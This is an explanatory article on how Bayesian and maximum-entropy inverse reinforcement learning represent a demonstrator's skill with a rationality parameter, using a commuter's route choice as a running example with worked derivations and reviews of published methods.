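# How Bayesian and maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning model a demonstrator's skill

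## Inferring a reward from imperfect behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out what someone wants from what they do. It infers a reward, a numerical score for what happens, from behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the reward and searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) gave two reasons to infer a reward. It may be interesting in itself, as when a scientist models how an animal learns, or a machine may need it to learn a task from an expert. Gleave and Toyer (2022) point out in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that people can easily demonstrate walking or driving but would struggle to write down a reward for either.

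A driver can get to work in twenty minutes on the highway or thirty on the river road, and this morning took the river road. The driver may like the view, or may have wanted to arrive early and chosen badly. Both explanations fit the observed route, so an observer who has to predict tomorrow's route, or program a car to drive this person to work, cannot choose between them without some assumption about how well the driver picks roads.

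Drivers often take slower routes, which may reflect preference or error. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) cites earlier research in which only 35% of 2,517 routes driven by 102 people were the fastest according to a commercial route planner. Later GPS studies found similar shares, about 34% in *Do People Use the Shortest Path?* (2015) and about 28% in *Searching for empirical evidence on traffic equilibrium* (2018). Preference explains some of this. When Ziebart and colleagues asked 21 students to choose among seven routes between two familiar places, no route won more than eight votes in any of six situations, such as rush hour or fresh snow. Nine of the students disliked exploring unfamiliar areas and eight liked it. But good routes are also hard to learn and drivers make mistakes, so the share of slower trips doesn't show how much is due to preference and how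 much to error.

Bayesian and maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning both represent the assumed skill of the demonstrator with a single number, β. At β = 0 the demonstrator chooses actions at random, and in the limit as β goes to infinity the demonstrator always takes the best action. The two methods use β in different equations, so they differ in what counts as a mistake.

### States, actions and values

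Both describe the demonstrator's situation as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states, the actions available in them, transition probabilities (the chance of each next state once the demonstrator acts), a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the demonstrator got there. The driver's morning needs four states. If every ten minutes on the road costs one unit of reward, it looks like this:

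| State | Action | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | Highway | Junction | −1 |
| Home | River road | Riverside | −2 |
| Junction | Straight on | Work | −1 |
| Junction | Through the town centre | Work | −3 |
| Riverside | Straight on | Work | −1 |

Arrival at work ends the trip, and the reward is zero after that. All five transitions here are certain, but transitions can also be probabilistic. In an example in Ramachandran and Amir, one action leads to three different states with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The same construction can also model much larger problems. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) modelled the roads around Pittsburgh with over 300,000 road segments as states and 900,000 transitions at intersections as actions, and fitted the model to GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers.

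A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. To value a policy, one adds up the rewards it brings on average, multiplying each by γ once for every step of delay. The quantity that matters most for what follows is the optimal action value, Q*(s, a). It is the total future reward expected from taking action a in state s and acting perfectly afterwards, and it satisfies

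Q*(s, a) = expected value of [ r + γ · max_b Q*(s′, b) ],

where r is the reward for the step, s′ the next state, and the maximum runs over the actions b available there. With γ = 0.9, the highway is worth −1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −1.9 and the river road −2 + 0.9 × (−1) = −2.9, so the highway is better by exactly 1.

That sum leaves out the turn through the town centre because Q* is calculated as if every driver who reaches the junction will go straight on, whatever their habits. A driver who always turns into town gets only −1 + 0.9 × (−3) = −3.7 from the highway, and would do better by the river.

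### Why even perfect behaviour fits many rewards

In the inverse problem, the rewards in the last column of the table are unknown. Ramachandran and Amir take their formulation from Stuart Russell, who posed the problem in 1998. The observer has measurements of the agent's behaviour and sensory inputs, along with a model of the environment, and must determine the reward that the agent is optimising. In the driver example, the observer knows the map and the discount, watches some trips, and has to infer the rewards.

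Suppose first that the driver is flawless, and every day takes the highway and then goes straight on. The rewards in the table explain this behaviour, but so do the same rewards doubled, and so do the rewards of someone who dislikes water and doesn't care about time. A column of zeros explains it too, because it makes every route equally good. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, the 2000 paper that brought the problem into machine learning, treats this degeneracy as a key issue in every version of the problem it considers.

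The paper also contains an exact description of the rewards that fit. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate it for rewards that depend only on the state: a policy π is optimal if and only if, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0.

R is the vector of state rewards, P_π and P_a contain the transition probabilities under the policy and under action a, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the value of following π from each state. Each line of the inequality therefore compares following π at the next step with taking a instead, then following π afterwards in both cases. The conditions are linear in R, so they define a region of rewards, which always includes R = 0.

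Amin and Singh trace the ambiguity to three causes. First, constant rewards make all behaviour optimal. Second, shifting or rescaling a reward does not affect behaviour. The rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) lead to the same choices in every possible environment, since the second list is the first with 1 subtracted and the result divided by 3. Third, the environment may lack situations in which two rewards would lead to different choices, as when a driver lives in a town without a river. Observing the demonstrator in other environments can resolve only this third problem.

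Ng and Russell chose among the rewards that fit by picking one that makes the observed policy beat the alternatives by as much as possible. That is reasonable for a flawless demonstrator. But suppose the driver takes the highway three days in four. A perfect chooser mixes two roads only when their values are exactly equal, so an observer who assumes perfection has to conclude that the driver is indifferent. The observer can't draw the more obvious conclusion that the driver prefers the highway and sometimes makes a mistake. Ziebart and colleagues raise a similar objection to a later margin-based method, because there is often no reward that makes imperfect behaviour both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives.

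### A choice rule with one number for skill

The usual repair is to let the demonstrator err, but less often when the error costs more. The softmax rule does this by making the probability of an action proportional to the exponential of β times its value:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q*(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q*(s, b)).

With Q* as the value, this is the Boltzmann model, the usual choice in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning; maximum-entropy methods put a different value in its place. To see what β does, divide the probability of one action by that of another. The denominators cancel, and taking logarithms leaves

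log [ P(a | s) / P(b | s) ] = β [ Q*(s, a) − Q*(s, b) ].

So the log-odds of choosing a over b equal β times the difference in their values. For the driver, whose roads differ by 1, the odds in favour of the highway are e^β to one. At β = 0.5 the driver takes the highway 62% of the time, at β = 1 it is 73%, and at β = 3 it is 95%. Small stakes still produce plenty of errors: if the roads differed by only 0.1, the driver with β = 3 would choose the better one just 57% of the time. (Notation varies between papers. Ramachandran and Amir write α for β, while *Showing versus Doing* (2016) uses a parameter λ equal to 1/β, so that a larger number there means a less skilled demonstrator.)

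*LESS is More* (2020) traces the rule, which is older than the field, to R. Duncan Luce's choice axiom. The axiom comes from econometrics and mathematical psychology and concerns discrete, distinct options. It implies that the odds between two options do not depend on which other options are available, which can produce wrong predictions when options are similar. If the driver's map listed the two carriageways of the highway as separate actions of equal value, then at β = 1 the probability of the river road would fall from 27% to 16%, though nothing about the driver had changed. Rival rules include the random-utility models mentioned in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), in which a person perturbs the value of each option at random and then takes the highest.

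A common argument for softmax uses entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a choice is. The entropy of a set of probabilities p is −Σ p log p, which is zero when one option is certain and greatest when all are equally likely. For the driver's two roads, with natural logarithms, it falls from 0.69 at β = 0 to 0.58 at β = 1 and 0.19 at β = 3. Under the principle of maximum entropy, we choose the highest-entropy distribution that agrees with what we know, since any other would build in information we don't have. Suppose we know only how much reward a person's choices earn on average. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) shows that the highest-entropy description of that person is then the softmax rule. The average reward determines β, which is lower the further that average falls short of the best possible reward. This justifies softmax as a cautious summary of limited knowledge, but it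 is not evidence that people actually choose this way.

### Skill, goals and beliefs

Calling β "skill" assumes that skill is measured against the demonstrator's own objective. *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations* (Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić, 2020) adopts a definition of this kind from a 2018 article by M. M. LaMar in *Psychometrika*, where expertise is the ability to choose the actions that best serve one's own internal objective. By this definition, a driver who reliably takes the slower river road is an expert if they love the river, but not if they want to save time.

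The distinction is clear in theory but hard to apply to data. Carreno-Medrano and colleagues tested their method on recordings of six people who each marked preferred roads and restricted areas on the plan of a simulated warehouse, then steered a robot through it by remote control. One person, user 07, produced the second-shortest path and never entered a restricted area. Two explanations of that run remained plausible after the analysis. Either the user was highly skilled and did not care about the preferred roads, or the user had little skill and did not care about avoiding the restricted areas. Averaging over both explanations gave a low estimate of the user's skill, even though the performance looked good.

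False beliefs are a separate matter. A driver who wrongly thinks the highway is closed will take the river road without liking it and without choosing badly, given what they believe. Carreno-Medrano and colleagues set such cases aside by assuming that observer and demonstrator share an understanding of how the task works, as does most work on β. When that assumption fails, the effects of false beliefs are folded into the estimate of β. Similarly, in traffic research, Cornacchia, Nanni and colleagues (2026) simulated drivers who ignore navigation apps by adding a small random deviation to the fastest route. In their paper, *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, that one deviation represents limited knowledge of the network, bounded rationality and cognitive biases. This may be harmless for predicting congestion, but it is riskier for inferring what drivers want,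 because biases push choices in a particular direction and random deviations do not. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) makes this point about the usual interpretation of β, which treats every departure from the reward as uniform noise.

### From one trip to a belief about the reward

The softmax rule is a behavioural model that turns a reward and a skill level into probabilities of actions. To infer the reward from the actions, an observer can use Bayes' theorem. The likelihood is the probability of the observed behaviour if a given reward were the true one. The prior is how plausible the observer found that reward before watching. The observer multiplies the two for each candidate reward, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. This gives the posterior, which is the observer's belief about the reward after watching.

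Suppose the observer considers only two rewards for the driver. Under the first, only time matters, as in the table of roads above. Under the second, the river road also brings 2 units of enjoyment, which raises its value from −2.9 to −0.9 and makes it the better road by 1. Most commuters care mainly about time, so the observer initially gives the second reward a probability of 20%. Then the driver takes the river road once.

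| Assumed β | Chance of the river road if only time matters | Chance of the river road if the driver enjoys it | Belief that the driver enjoys it, after one trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 62% | 29% |
| 1 | 27% | 73% | 40% |
| 3 | 5% | 95% | 83% |

The trip, the map and the prior are the same in every row. An observer who assumes the driver chooses moderately well (β = 1) still thinks a mistake is more likely than a taste for rivers, while one who assumes the driver chooses well (β = 3) is fairly sure the driver likes rivers. In practice, researchers often leave β at a default value. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), which covers methods that learn a reward from people's judgements of a system's behaviour, the common form of the model omits β, which is equivalent to setting it to 1.

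Each further morning on the river road multiplies the odds in favour of enjoyment by e^β, so three mornings at β = 1 change the odds as much as one at β = 3. Repeated trips can also provide evidence against the all-zero reward, which no amount of flawless behaviour could rule out. Under softmax, a driver with that reward takes each road half the time, whatever their skill. If the observer records 73 highway trips in 100, that record is about 60,000 times as probable under the time-only reward with β = 1 as under the all-zero reward.

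## Skill in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

The observer in the last example compared only two rewards for the driver. Ramachandran and Amir applied the same reasoning to every possible assignment of rewards to a problem's states. Most later Bayesian methods use the same likelihood and also fix β in advance.

### The 2007 model

Ramachandran and Amir call the demonstrator the expert and leave open how the expert decides what to do, but they make two assumptions. First, the expert is trying to maximise total reward, which rules out an agent that sometimes acts at random to explore. Second, the expert follows a stationary policy, so the probability of each action in a state does not depend on the time or on earlier events. A driver who is still learning the roads violates the second assumption, because the driver's choices change from month to month. Because the policy is stationary,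 the observer can treat the expert's choices as independent and multiply their probabilities.

For a record of k choices, (s₁, a₁) to (s_k, a_k), the posterior is

P(R | record) ∝ P(R) × ∏ᵢ [ exp(β Q*(sᵢ, aᵢ, R)) / Σ_b exp(β Q*(sᵢ, b, R)) ].

P(R) is the prior, and the product applies the Boltzmann model to each choice. Q* now takes R as an argument because each candidate reward has its own optimal action values.

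The sum over b depends on R, but Ramachandran and Amir write it as a normalising constant, and their formula for the posterior treats it as independent of R. Without the sum, the posterior would rise with the total Q* of the observed actions, and under a uniform prior the most probable reward function would be one that gives every state the maximum reward, whatever the expert did. Choi and Kim (2011) restore the sum explicitly in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, as do most later papers.

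Ramachandran and Amir describe β as the "degree of confidence we have in" the expert's "ability to choose actions with high value". On this reading, β reflects the observer's knowledge at least as much as the expert's skill. A cautious observer who knows little about a superb driver might assign the driver a low β. In a footnote, they concede that the probabilities should also be conditioned on β, but find it "simpler to treat" β "as just a parameter of the distribution". The observer therefore has to choose a value for β before seeing any behaviour.

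### How β sets the width of the posterior

Suppose the driver takes the highway on 73 mornings out of 100, and the observer wants to know d, the highway's value minus the river road's. Before watching, the observer finds every d equally plausible. The odds of choosing the highway are e^(βd), so the observer estimates that βd is close to log(73/27), or about 1.

| Assumed β | Most probable d | Range holding 95% of the posterior |
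|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 to 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.2 to 0.5 |

An observer who assumes the demonstrator is more skilled infers a weaker preference and is more certain of its size. The demonstrator's recorded choices constrain only the product βd, where β is skill and d is the strength of the preference, so assuming a higher β shrinks both the estimate of d and its range of plausible values by the same factor.

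If the driver instead took the highway on all 100 mornings, the likelihood would keep rising as d grew, so no finite d would fit best. The likelihood reaches half its upper limit at d = 5 when β = 1, and at d = 1.7 when β = 3. Above these values, all larger values of d fit about equally well, so only the prior limits how strong a preference the observer can infer. The choice of β then mostly affects the lower end of the range of plausible values of d.

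### Priors and the PolicyWalk sampler

Ramachandran and Amir suggest several priors, most of which treat the states' rewards as independent. An observer who knows nothing about the rewards can use a uniform prior between −Rmax and Rmax. A Gaussian or Laplacian prior, which concentrates the rewards near zero, suits problems where most states probably matter little. For planning problems with a few valuable goals, they propose a Beta distribution with peaks at both ends of the range. If the expert's policy is optimal and the observer knows all of it, the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior is the one Ng and Russell's earlier algorithm returns.

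The posterior has no convenient formula for its mean, so they estimate the mean from samples. Their sampler, PolicyWalk, is a Markov chain Monte Carlo method: it moves at random among candidate rewards in such a way that, in the long run, it visits each in proportion to its posterior probability. It starts from a random point on a grid of reward vectors, finds the optimal policy there, and then repeats four steps:

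1. Pick a neighbouring reward vector at random.
2. Calculate the value of every action under the new rewards, with the current policy unchanged. This is cheap, because for a fixed policy the values are linear in the rewards.
3. If some action now beats the one the policy prescribes, repair the policy with policy iteration, a standard planning algorithm. Starting from the old policy, this usually takes only a few rounds.
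4. Move to the new reward with probability min(1, P_new/P_old), where the P's are posterior probabilities, and otherwise stay put.

The posterior's normalizing constant cancels in the last step, so nobody has to compute it. A larger β makes the posterior steeper, so at that step the chain rejects more of the moves that would take it from one plausible group of rewards to another.

### A speed guarantee for nearly random experts

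A sampler of this kind is useful only if it approaches the posterior in a reasonable time. Ramachandran and Amir prove that PolicyWalk comes within ε of the posterior in O(N² log 1/ε) steps for a problem with N states, provided that the prior is uniform and Rmax is of order 1/N.

The proof uses a 1993 result by Applegate and Kannan about functions whose logarithm is almost concave, meaning that it has nearly a single hill. If the logarithm falls short of concavity by at most c, the bound on the number of steps contains a factor e^(2c). For this posterior,

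c = 2βN·Rmax / (1 − γ).

N stands here for the number of observed choices as well as the number of states. When Rmax is of order 1/N, the two cancel, and c stays constant however large the problem becomes. (The proof leaves out the sum over actions, but a similar argument works with the sum included.)

At a fixed β, the condition on Rmax limits how skilled an expert the model can describe. In their view it is not really a restriction, because multiplying the estimated rewards by a positive constant afterwards does not change the optimal policy. But dividing all rewards by N does change the likelihood. It divides every difference in value by N, so the model describes a much less skilled expert. Two actions in the same state can differ in value by at most 2Rmax/(1 − γ). With N = 1000, Rmax = 1/1000, γ = 0.9 and β = 1, the log-odds of choosing one action over another therefore cannot exceed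 0.02. Even under the most favourable reward in the permitted range, the expert would choose the better of two actions only 50.5% of the time.

Raising β in proportion to N fixes this. At β = 1000 the log-odds can reach 20, which is enough to model a near-perfect expert. But β also appears in c, which rises to 20,000, and the factor e^(2c) becomes e^40,000. The polynomial guarantee therefore covers only experts who choose almost at random.

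PolicyWalk may still be fast for skilled experts, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) reports that PolicyWalk needed 0.86 seconds for each effectively independent sample on a grid of 9 states and 246 seconds on a grid of 144. The time grew 287-fold for 16 times as many states, close to the 256-fold increase that N² would give, even though the prior allowed rewards far larger than 1/N. These results show no sign of an exponential slowdown, although a few small grids can't establish how the method behaves in general, and PolicyWalk was already impractical at 144 states.

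### Experts who do not follow the softmax rule

For their main experiments, Ramachandran and Amir generated random decision processes with 10 to 1,000 states and built two kinds of expert. They trained one with Q-learning, which estimates Q* by trial and error, and stopped just short of the optimal policy. The other planned only k steps ahead, with k slightly below the full horizon. They compared PolicyWalk under a uniform prior with Ng and Russell's algorithm. They measured the distance between the inferred and true rewards, and the value lost by acting on the inferred one. PolicyWalk did substantially better on both measures. In a further test on simulated adventure games, a prior that links the rewards of similar states did better than the uniform and Gaussian priors.

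Learners and short-sighted planners don't make mistakes in the way the Boltzmann likelihood assumes. A Boltzmann demonstrator samples a new action on every visit to a state, and errs less often when an error would lose more value. A learner that acts on a wrong estimate repeats the same error each time it returns to a state, and a planner that looks only k steps ahead errs where the important consequences lie further away. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that Boltzmann rationality "is not itself a model of learning or exploration". Its demonstrator applies a softmax to its current estimate of the values, and the paper separately assumes that the estimate's accumulated error grows more slowly than the number of steps. Such a demonstrator can err because β is low or because the estimate is still poor.

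The 2007 results suggest that the method is robust, since it worked on data that its own model did not produce. However, Ng and Russell's algorithm was an easy baseline to beat, because it assumes an optimal expert and neither expert in the experiments was optimal. Ramachandran and Amir also do not report the value of β they used, so it is unclear how much the results depended on choosing it well.

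### The mean and the peak of the posterior

An observer who needs a single reward has to derive one from the posterior. Ramachandran and Amir recommend the mean, and prove that the best policy for the mean reward minimises the expected loss over the posterior. Choi and Kim argue instead for the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, the reward where the posterior peaks, and find it by gradient ascent.

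Their example has five states in a row, with true rewards 0.1, 0, 0, 0 and 1. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, while the other always returns to the first state. The demonstrator follows the optimal policy, which is to try to move right in every state. The observer knows the three zero rewards and has to infer the two end rewards. Even when the priors are centred on the true values, the policy that is optimal for the posterior mean chooses the wrong action in the first state. With a uniform prior, it chooses the wrong action in the first two states. The MAP estimate gives the correct policy under both priors.

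Varying β shows why the two results are compatible. The rewards that make all the demonstrated actions optimal form a convex region, since linear inequalities define it. As β grows, the posterior concentrates in that region, and the average of points in a convex region also lies inside it. The mean fails in the example because the assumed β allows for errors that this demonstrator never made. Minimising expected loss is still sensible for an observer who suspects such errors.

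Choi and Kim also compared MAP with PolicyWalk on larger grids, using the same likelihood and β for both. With the correct Gaussian prior, the MAP policy lost less value in all four settings where PolicyWalk produced a result. The difference was large in one setting (0.16 against 2.21) and small in the others (for instance, 0.45 against 0.54). With a uniform prior, the MAP policy lost less value in three of the four. They also prove that several earlier algorithms compute MAP estimates with a suitable prior and likelihood. These include the 2008 maximum-entropy method, which corresponds to a uniform prior and so differs from the Bayesian approach mainly in its likelihood.

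### Treating β as unknown

Giving β a prior instead of a fixed value changes how evidence accumulates. Suppose the highway is better by exactly 1 and an observer thinks β is equally likely to be 0.5 or 3. This observer gives a highway trip tomorrow a probability of 79%, the same as an observer who fixes β at 1.31. But the uncertain observer gives ten highway trips in a row a probability of 31%, compared with 9% for the observer with the fixed β, because early good choices suggest a skilled driver who will keep choosing well. After the ten trips, the uncertain observer is 99% sure that β is 3.

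Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, built this uncertainty into the model. They place a joint prior on rewards and policies, made up of a prior on the reward and a prior on the demonstrator's policy given that reward. In their main version the policy is a softmax over Q*, so the policy prior reduces to a prior on β, for which they use a gamma distribution. Their simplest sampler draws a reward and a β from their priors and calculates the likelihood of the observed actions under the resulting policy. It then accepts the pair with a probability that depends on how this likelihood compares with the current pair's. The accepted pairs represent joint beliefs about reward and skill. The framework could also model other kinds of imperfection, for example through a prior on how far the demonstrator's policy falls short of the best one.

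They tested the method on random decision processes and random mazes, with 100 runs of each experiment. Under the demonstrator's true reward, the policies it recovered were better than the demonstrator's own, even when the demonstrator was nearly optimal. Their version of the 2007 method generally failed to improve on the demonstrator and was sometimes much worse, which they attribute to that method's "very restrictive and somewhat ad hoc prior".

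Two features of the experiment weaken this as evidence that inferring β helps. First, the demonstrators followed a softmax over Q*, so the new method's model was exactly right. Second, the acceptance rule that Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis give for the 2007 method compares exponentials of β times the summed values, without the sum over actions in the denominator. As explained above, a posterior of that form favours high rewards everywhere, so the omission could account for much of the 2007 method's poor performance, however β is treated.

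Choi and Kim (2014), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, offer a cleaner comparison because they keep the denominator. They give β a gamma prior with both parameters equal to 1, so its density is proportional to e^(−β). They also fit the mean and spread of the prior on each reward to the data, then use gradient ascent to find the most probable combination of reward and β. Unlike Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis's sampler, this method returns one estimate of skill and does not carry the remaining uncertainty about β into the reward. The division between β and the size of the reward also depends on the priors, since behaviour alone cannot determine it.

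The experiments used grids on which moves failed 30% of the time. Choi and Kim compared the hierarchical model with ordinary Bayesian inference at β = 1 and with the maximum-entropy method, and judged each by how much value its policy lost under the true reward.

| Demonstrator | Result |
|---|---|
| Optimal | The hierarchical model estimated β well above 1, clearly beat the fixed-β version and roughly matched maximum entropy |
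| Picks at random among actions whose Q* is within ε of the best | The hierarchical model did best at every ε |
| Plans only h steps ahead | The hierarchical model beat the fixed-β version and roughly matched maximum entropy |

With the demonstrators in the second row, the fixed-β method's loss was lowest at an intermediate ε and rose when the demonstrator was either better or worse than that. Choi and Kim interpret this ε as the level of error that corresponds to β = 1. When ε was large, all three methods found policies that beat the demonstrator's. None did so with the short-sighted planners, which Choi and Kim argue is because a constant level of error cannot represent someone who plans well up to a horizon but not beyond it.

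These results support learning the demonstrator's skill, β, but the hierarchical model also learns the prior on the reward, and Choi and Kim credit both for its advantage. The U-shape is more specific evidence because it shows how one fixed value of β performs as the demonstrator's quality varies.

They also applied the methods to 1,861 taxi trips in San Francisco, on a network of 20,518 road segments. The hierarchical model predicted turns and routes best, followed by the fixed-β version. Maximum entropy did worse than a simple heuristic that set rewards according to how often drivers used each type of road. This test can't show whether the estimates of skill were right, because the drivers' true β is unknown.

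### Fixed β in recent methods

Recent research has concentrated on the amount of computation the posterior requires, and has mostly returned to a fixed β. ValueWalk, the method that Bajgar and colleagues introduced in 2024, still relies on the observer to supply β, but it reverses the order of PolicyWalk's calculation. It proposes action values and deduces the rewards from them, which takes one application of the equation that defines Q*, whereas getting from rewards to Q* means solving a planning problem. On a nine-state grid its samples matched PolicyWalk's, and on the 144-state grid it took 0.77 seconds per effective sample, compared with 246 for PolicyWalk.

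Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, go further by giving up sampling. Their method, QVIRL, searches among Gaussian distributions over Q* for one that approximates the posterior, which makes it fast enough to learn from the raw pixels of Atari games. Its predictions also show how uncertainty about the reward can look like a lack of skill. For two actions whose values differ by m on average, with variance v, the predicted log-odds of the better one are approximately

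βm / √(1 + 3β²v/π²).

With β = 2 and a mean difference in value of m = 1 between two actions, an observer who is certain of the values expects the demonstrator to choose the better action 88% of the time. If the observer is uncertain and the difference has variance v = 1, the figure drops to 79%, as though the demonstrator were less skilled. When v is very large, β hardly affects the prediction.

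QVIRL's posterior was well calibrated in a test on 100 random grids. Its 90% intervals contained the true reward of a state 90% of the time, compared with 52% for AVRIL, an earlier variational method. But the researchers gave QVIRL the demonstrators' true β, which was 2, and they also supplied the true β in their other main experiments. The result therefore shows good calibration only when the observer already knows how skilled the demonstrator is. In a separate test with mismatched values, slightly underestimating β tended to do less harm than overestimating it. The researchers leave inferring β from the demonstrations to future work.

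Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, also set β to 5 in all their main experiments, even though their method infers how many different rewards a group of demonstrators has. Their sensitivity tests vary two other settings but not β. They take their likelihood from Ramachandran and Amir but compute the action values by soft value iteration, as maximum-entropy methods do. Soft value iteration replaces the maximum in the equation for Q* with a smoothed version, so their β multiplies a different quantity from the β in the 2007 model.

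## Skill in maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

Maximum-entropy methods derive an exponential rule from averages of what the demonstrator did, whereas the Boltzmann likelihood starts from a rule for how the demonstrator picks each action. Ziebart and colleagues published the first maximum-entropy method in 2008. It has no skill parameter, but skill still affects what it infers, because a more reliable demonstrator appears to have a larger reward. Later versions can include a separate parameter for skill. The approach is still in use. For example, *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fits its reward by matching averages in sampled data.

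### From averages to reward weights

A feature is something the observer can count along a path, such as minutes on the road or left turns. The method assumes the reward of a path is a weighted sum of its features, θ·f, where f lists the counts and θ lists the unknown weights. Abbeel and Ng showed in 2004 that, under this assumption, a policy with the same average feature counts as the demonstrator earns the same average reward, whatever the weights are. An imitator can therefore aim to match those average counts without knowing θ.

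Usually many kinds of behaviour match the observed averages. Suppose a driver can get to work in 20 minutes by the direct highway route, 30 by the river road, or 40 by leaving the highway for the town centre, and the observer knows only that the trips average 23 minutes. The driver might take the direct route on 70% of mornings and the river road on the rest, or the direct route on 85% and the town centre on 15%. Both mixtures fit the average, so it gives no reason to prefer either. The principle of maximum entropy selects the most random mixture that averages 23 minutes, which is 75% direct, 20% river road and 5% town centre.

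To derive this for any set of paths, write P(ζ) for the probability of path ζ and f̃ for the demonstrator's average feature counts. The observer maximises the entropy of P under two constraints: the probabilities add up to one, and the average features under P equal f̃. The standard technique attaches a Lagrange multiplier to each constraint, here μ for the sum and θ for the features, and looks for a stationary point of

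−Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ) + θ·(Σ P(ζ) f_ζ − f̃) + μ(Σ P(ζ) − 1).

Setting the derivative with respect to each P(ζ) to zero gives −log P(ζ) − 1 + θ·f_ζ + μ = 0, and therefore

P(ζ) = exp(θ·f_ζ) / Z(θ), with Z(θ) = Σ exp(θ·f_ζ).

This is the path model. The multipliers θ behave like reward weights, because the probability of a path depends only on θ·f and rises with it. The driver example has one weight, −0.134 per minute.

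Each multiplier also matters for skill because it is the rate at which the highest attainable entropy falls as the required average of its feature rises. If the driver's average rose slightly from 23 minutes, the entropy of the observer's best description could increase at a rate of 0.134 per extra minute. As the average approaches 20 minutes, the fastest possible, almost no randomness remains and the multiplier's magnitude grows without limit.

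### Fitting the weights

Finding θ is the same as maximising the likelihood of the demonstrated paths. The average log-likelihood is θ·f̃ − log Z(θ), and its gradient is

f̃ − Σ P(ζ) f_ζ,

the demonstrator's average features minus the model's. At θ = 0 all three routes are equally likely and the model averages 30 minutes. The gradient is then 23 − 30 = −7, so the first step gives time a negative weight. The fit stops when the averages agree. When transitions are certain, the log-likelihood has a single hill, so any sensible optimiser finds the top. The Boltzmann likelihood can have several peaks, as Ziebart, Maas and colleagues pointed out in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control* (2009).

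The gradient needs an average over all paths, and their number grows exponentially with their length. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing them by working through the states twice:

1. The backward pass starts at the destination, where Z = 1. For each action, it multiplies the exponential of the immediate reward by the Z of the next state, which gives Z_a. Adding these over the actions available in a state gives Z_s, the total exponentiated reward of all paths from there.
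2. The probability of an action is Z_a / Z_s.
3. The forward pass starts at the beginning of the trip and spreads probability over later states according to those action probabilities. Adding up the visits to each state gives the model's average features.

At the fitted weight, Z_a is 0.262 for going straight on from the junction and 0.018 for turning into town, so the driver goes straight on 94% of the time. By the same calculation, the driver at home chooses the highway 80% of the time. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 75% for the direct route, as before.

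### Skill as the length of θ

The path model has no separate parameter for skill. If a driver has reward weights w and skill β, the fit returns only their product, θ = βw, so for the same w, greater skill makes θ longer. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) describes the model as tacitly fixing 1/β, in the notation used here, at 1.

When a demonstrator repeatedly chooses between two paths, the odds of choosing the better one equal the exponential of the reward difference. The inferred difference is therefore ln 9, or about 2.2, for a demonstrator who chooses the better path 9 times in 10, and ln 99, or about 4.6, for one who chooses it 99 times in 100. The second demonstrator may care no more about the outcome than the first and just make fewer mistakes. If a demonstrator always chooses the better path, the estimate goes to infinity, as it would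 for the driver who took the highway on all 100 trips if there were no prior.

A perfect record also falls outside the standard theory, because the theorem behind the 2010 version of the method assumes that every action has some positive probability. *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) notes that a simple change handles the remaining cases, which is to let the features match only to within a small tolerance ε. Dudík and Schapire had shown in 2006 that, in ordinary maximum-entropy problems, such a tolerance amounts to subtracting from the log-likelihood a penalty of ε times the absolute value of each weight. This penalty is a regulariser, a term that discourages large weights. In the two-path case, the tolerance allows the model's share of good choices to fall ε below the observed share, and the penalty makes it do so.

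| Share of good choices | Inferred reward difference, exact match | Inferred reward difference, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 in 10 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| 99 in 100 | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| All | infinite | 2.9 |

With the tolerance, no record can produce a difference above ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.9. The regulariser therefore caps the estimated skill, so the perfect demonstrator looks almost the same as the one who errs once in a hundred choices.

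The tolerance makes statistical sense because averages from a few demonstrations are uncertain. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, gives a 95% margin of 0.136 for 100 choices and 0.014 for 10,000. Using these margins as tolerances caps the difference at 1.9 and 4.3, respectively. The highest possible skill estimate therefore rises with the amount of data, even for a demonstrator who never errs.

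Some cap remains even without the penalty. With a perfect record, gradient ascent increases the difference only about as fast as the logarithm of the number of steps, so the result depends on when the observer stops. The 2008 experiments used exponentiated gradient descent, which itself restrains the weights in much the same way as the penalty. The length of θ for a near-perfect demonstrator therefore depends as much on the fitting procedure as on the demonstrator.

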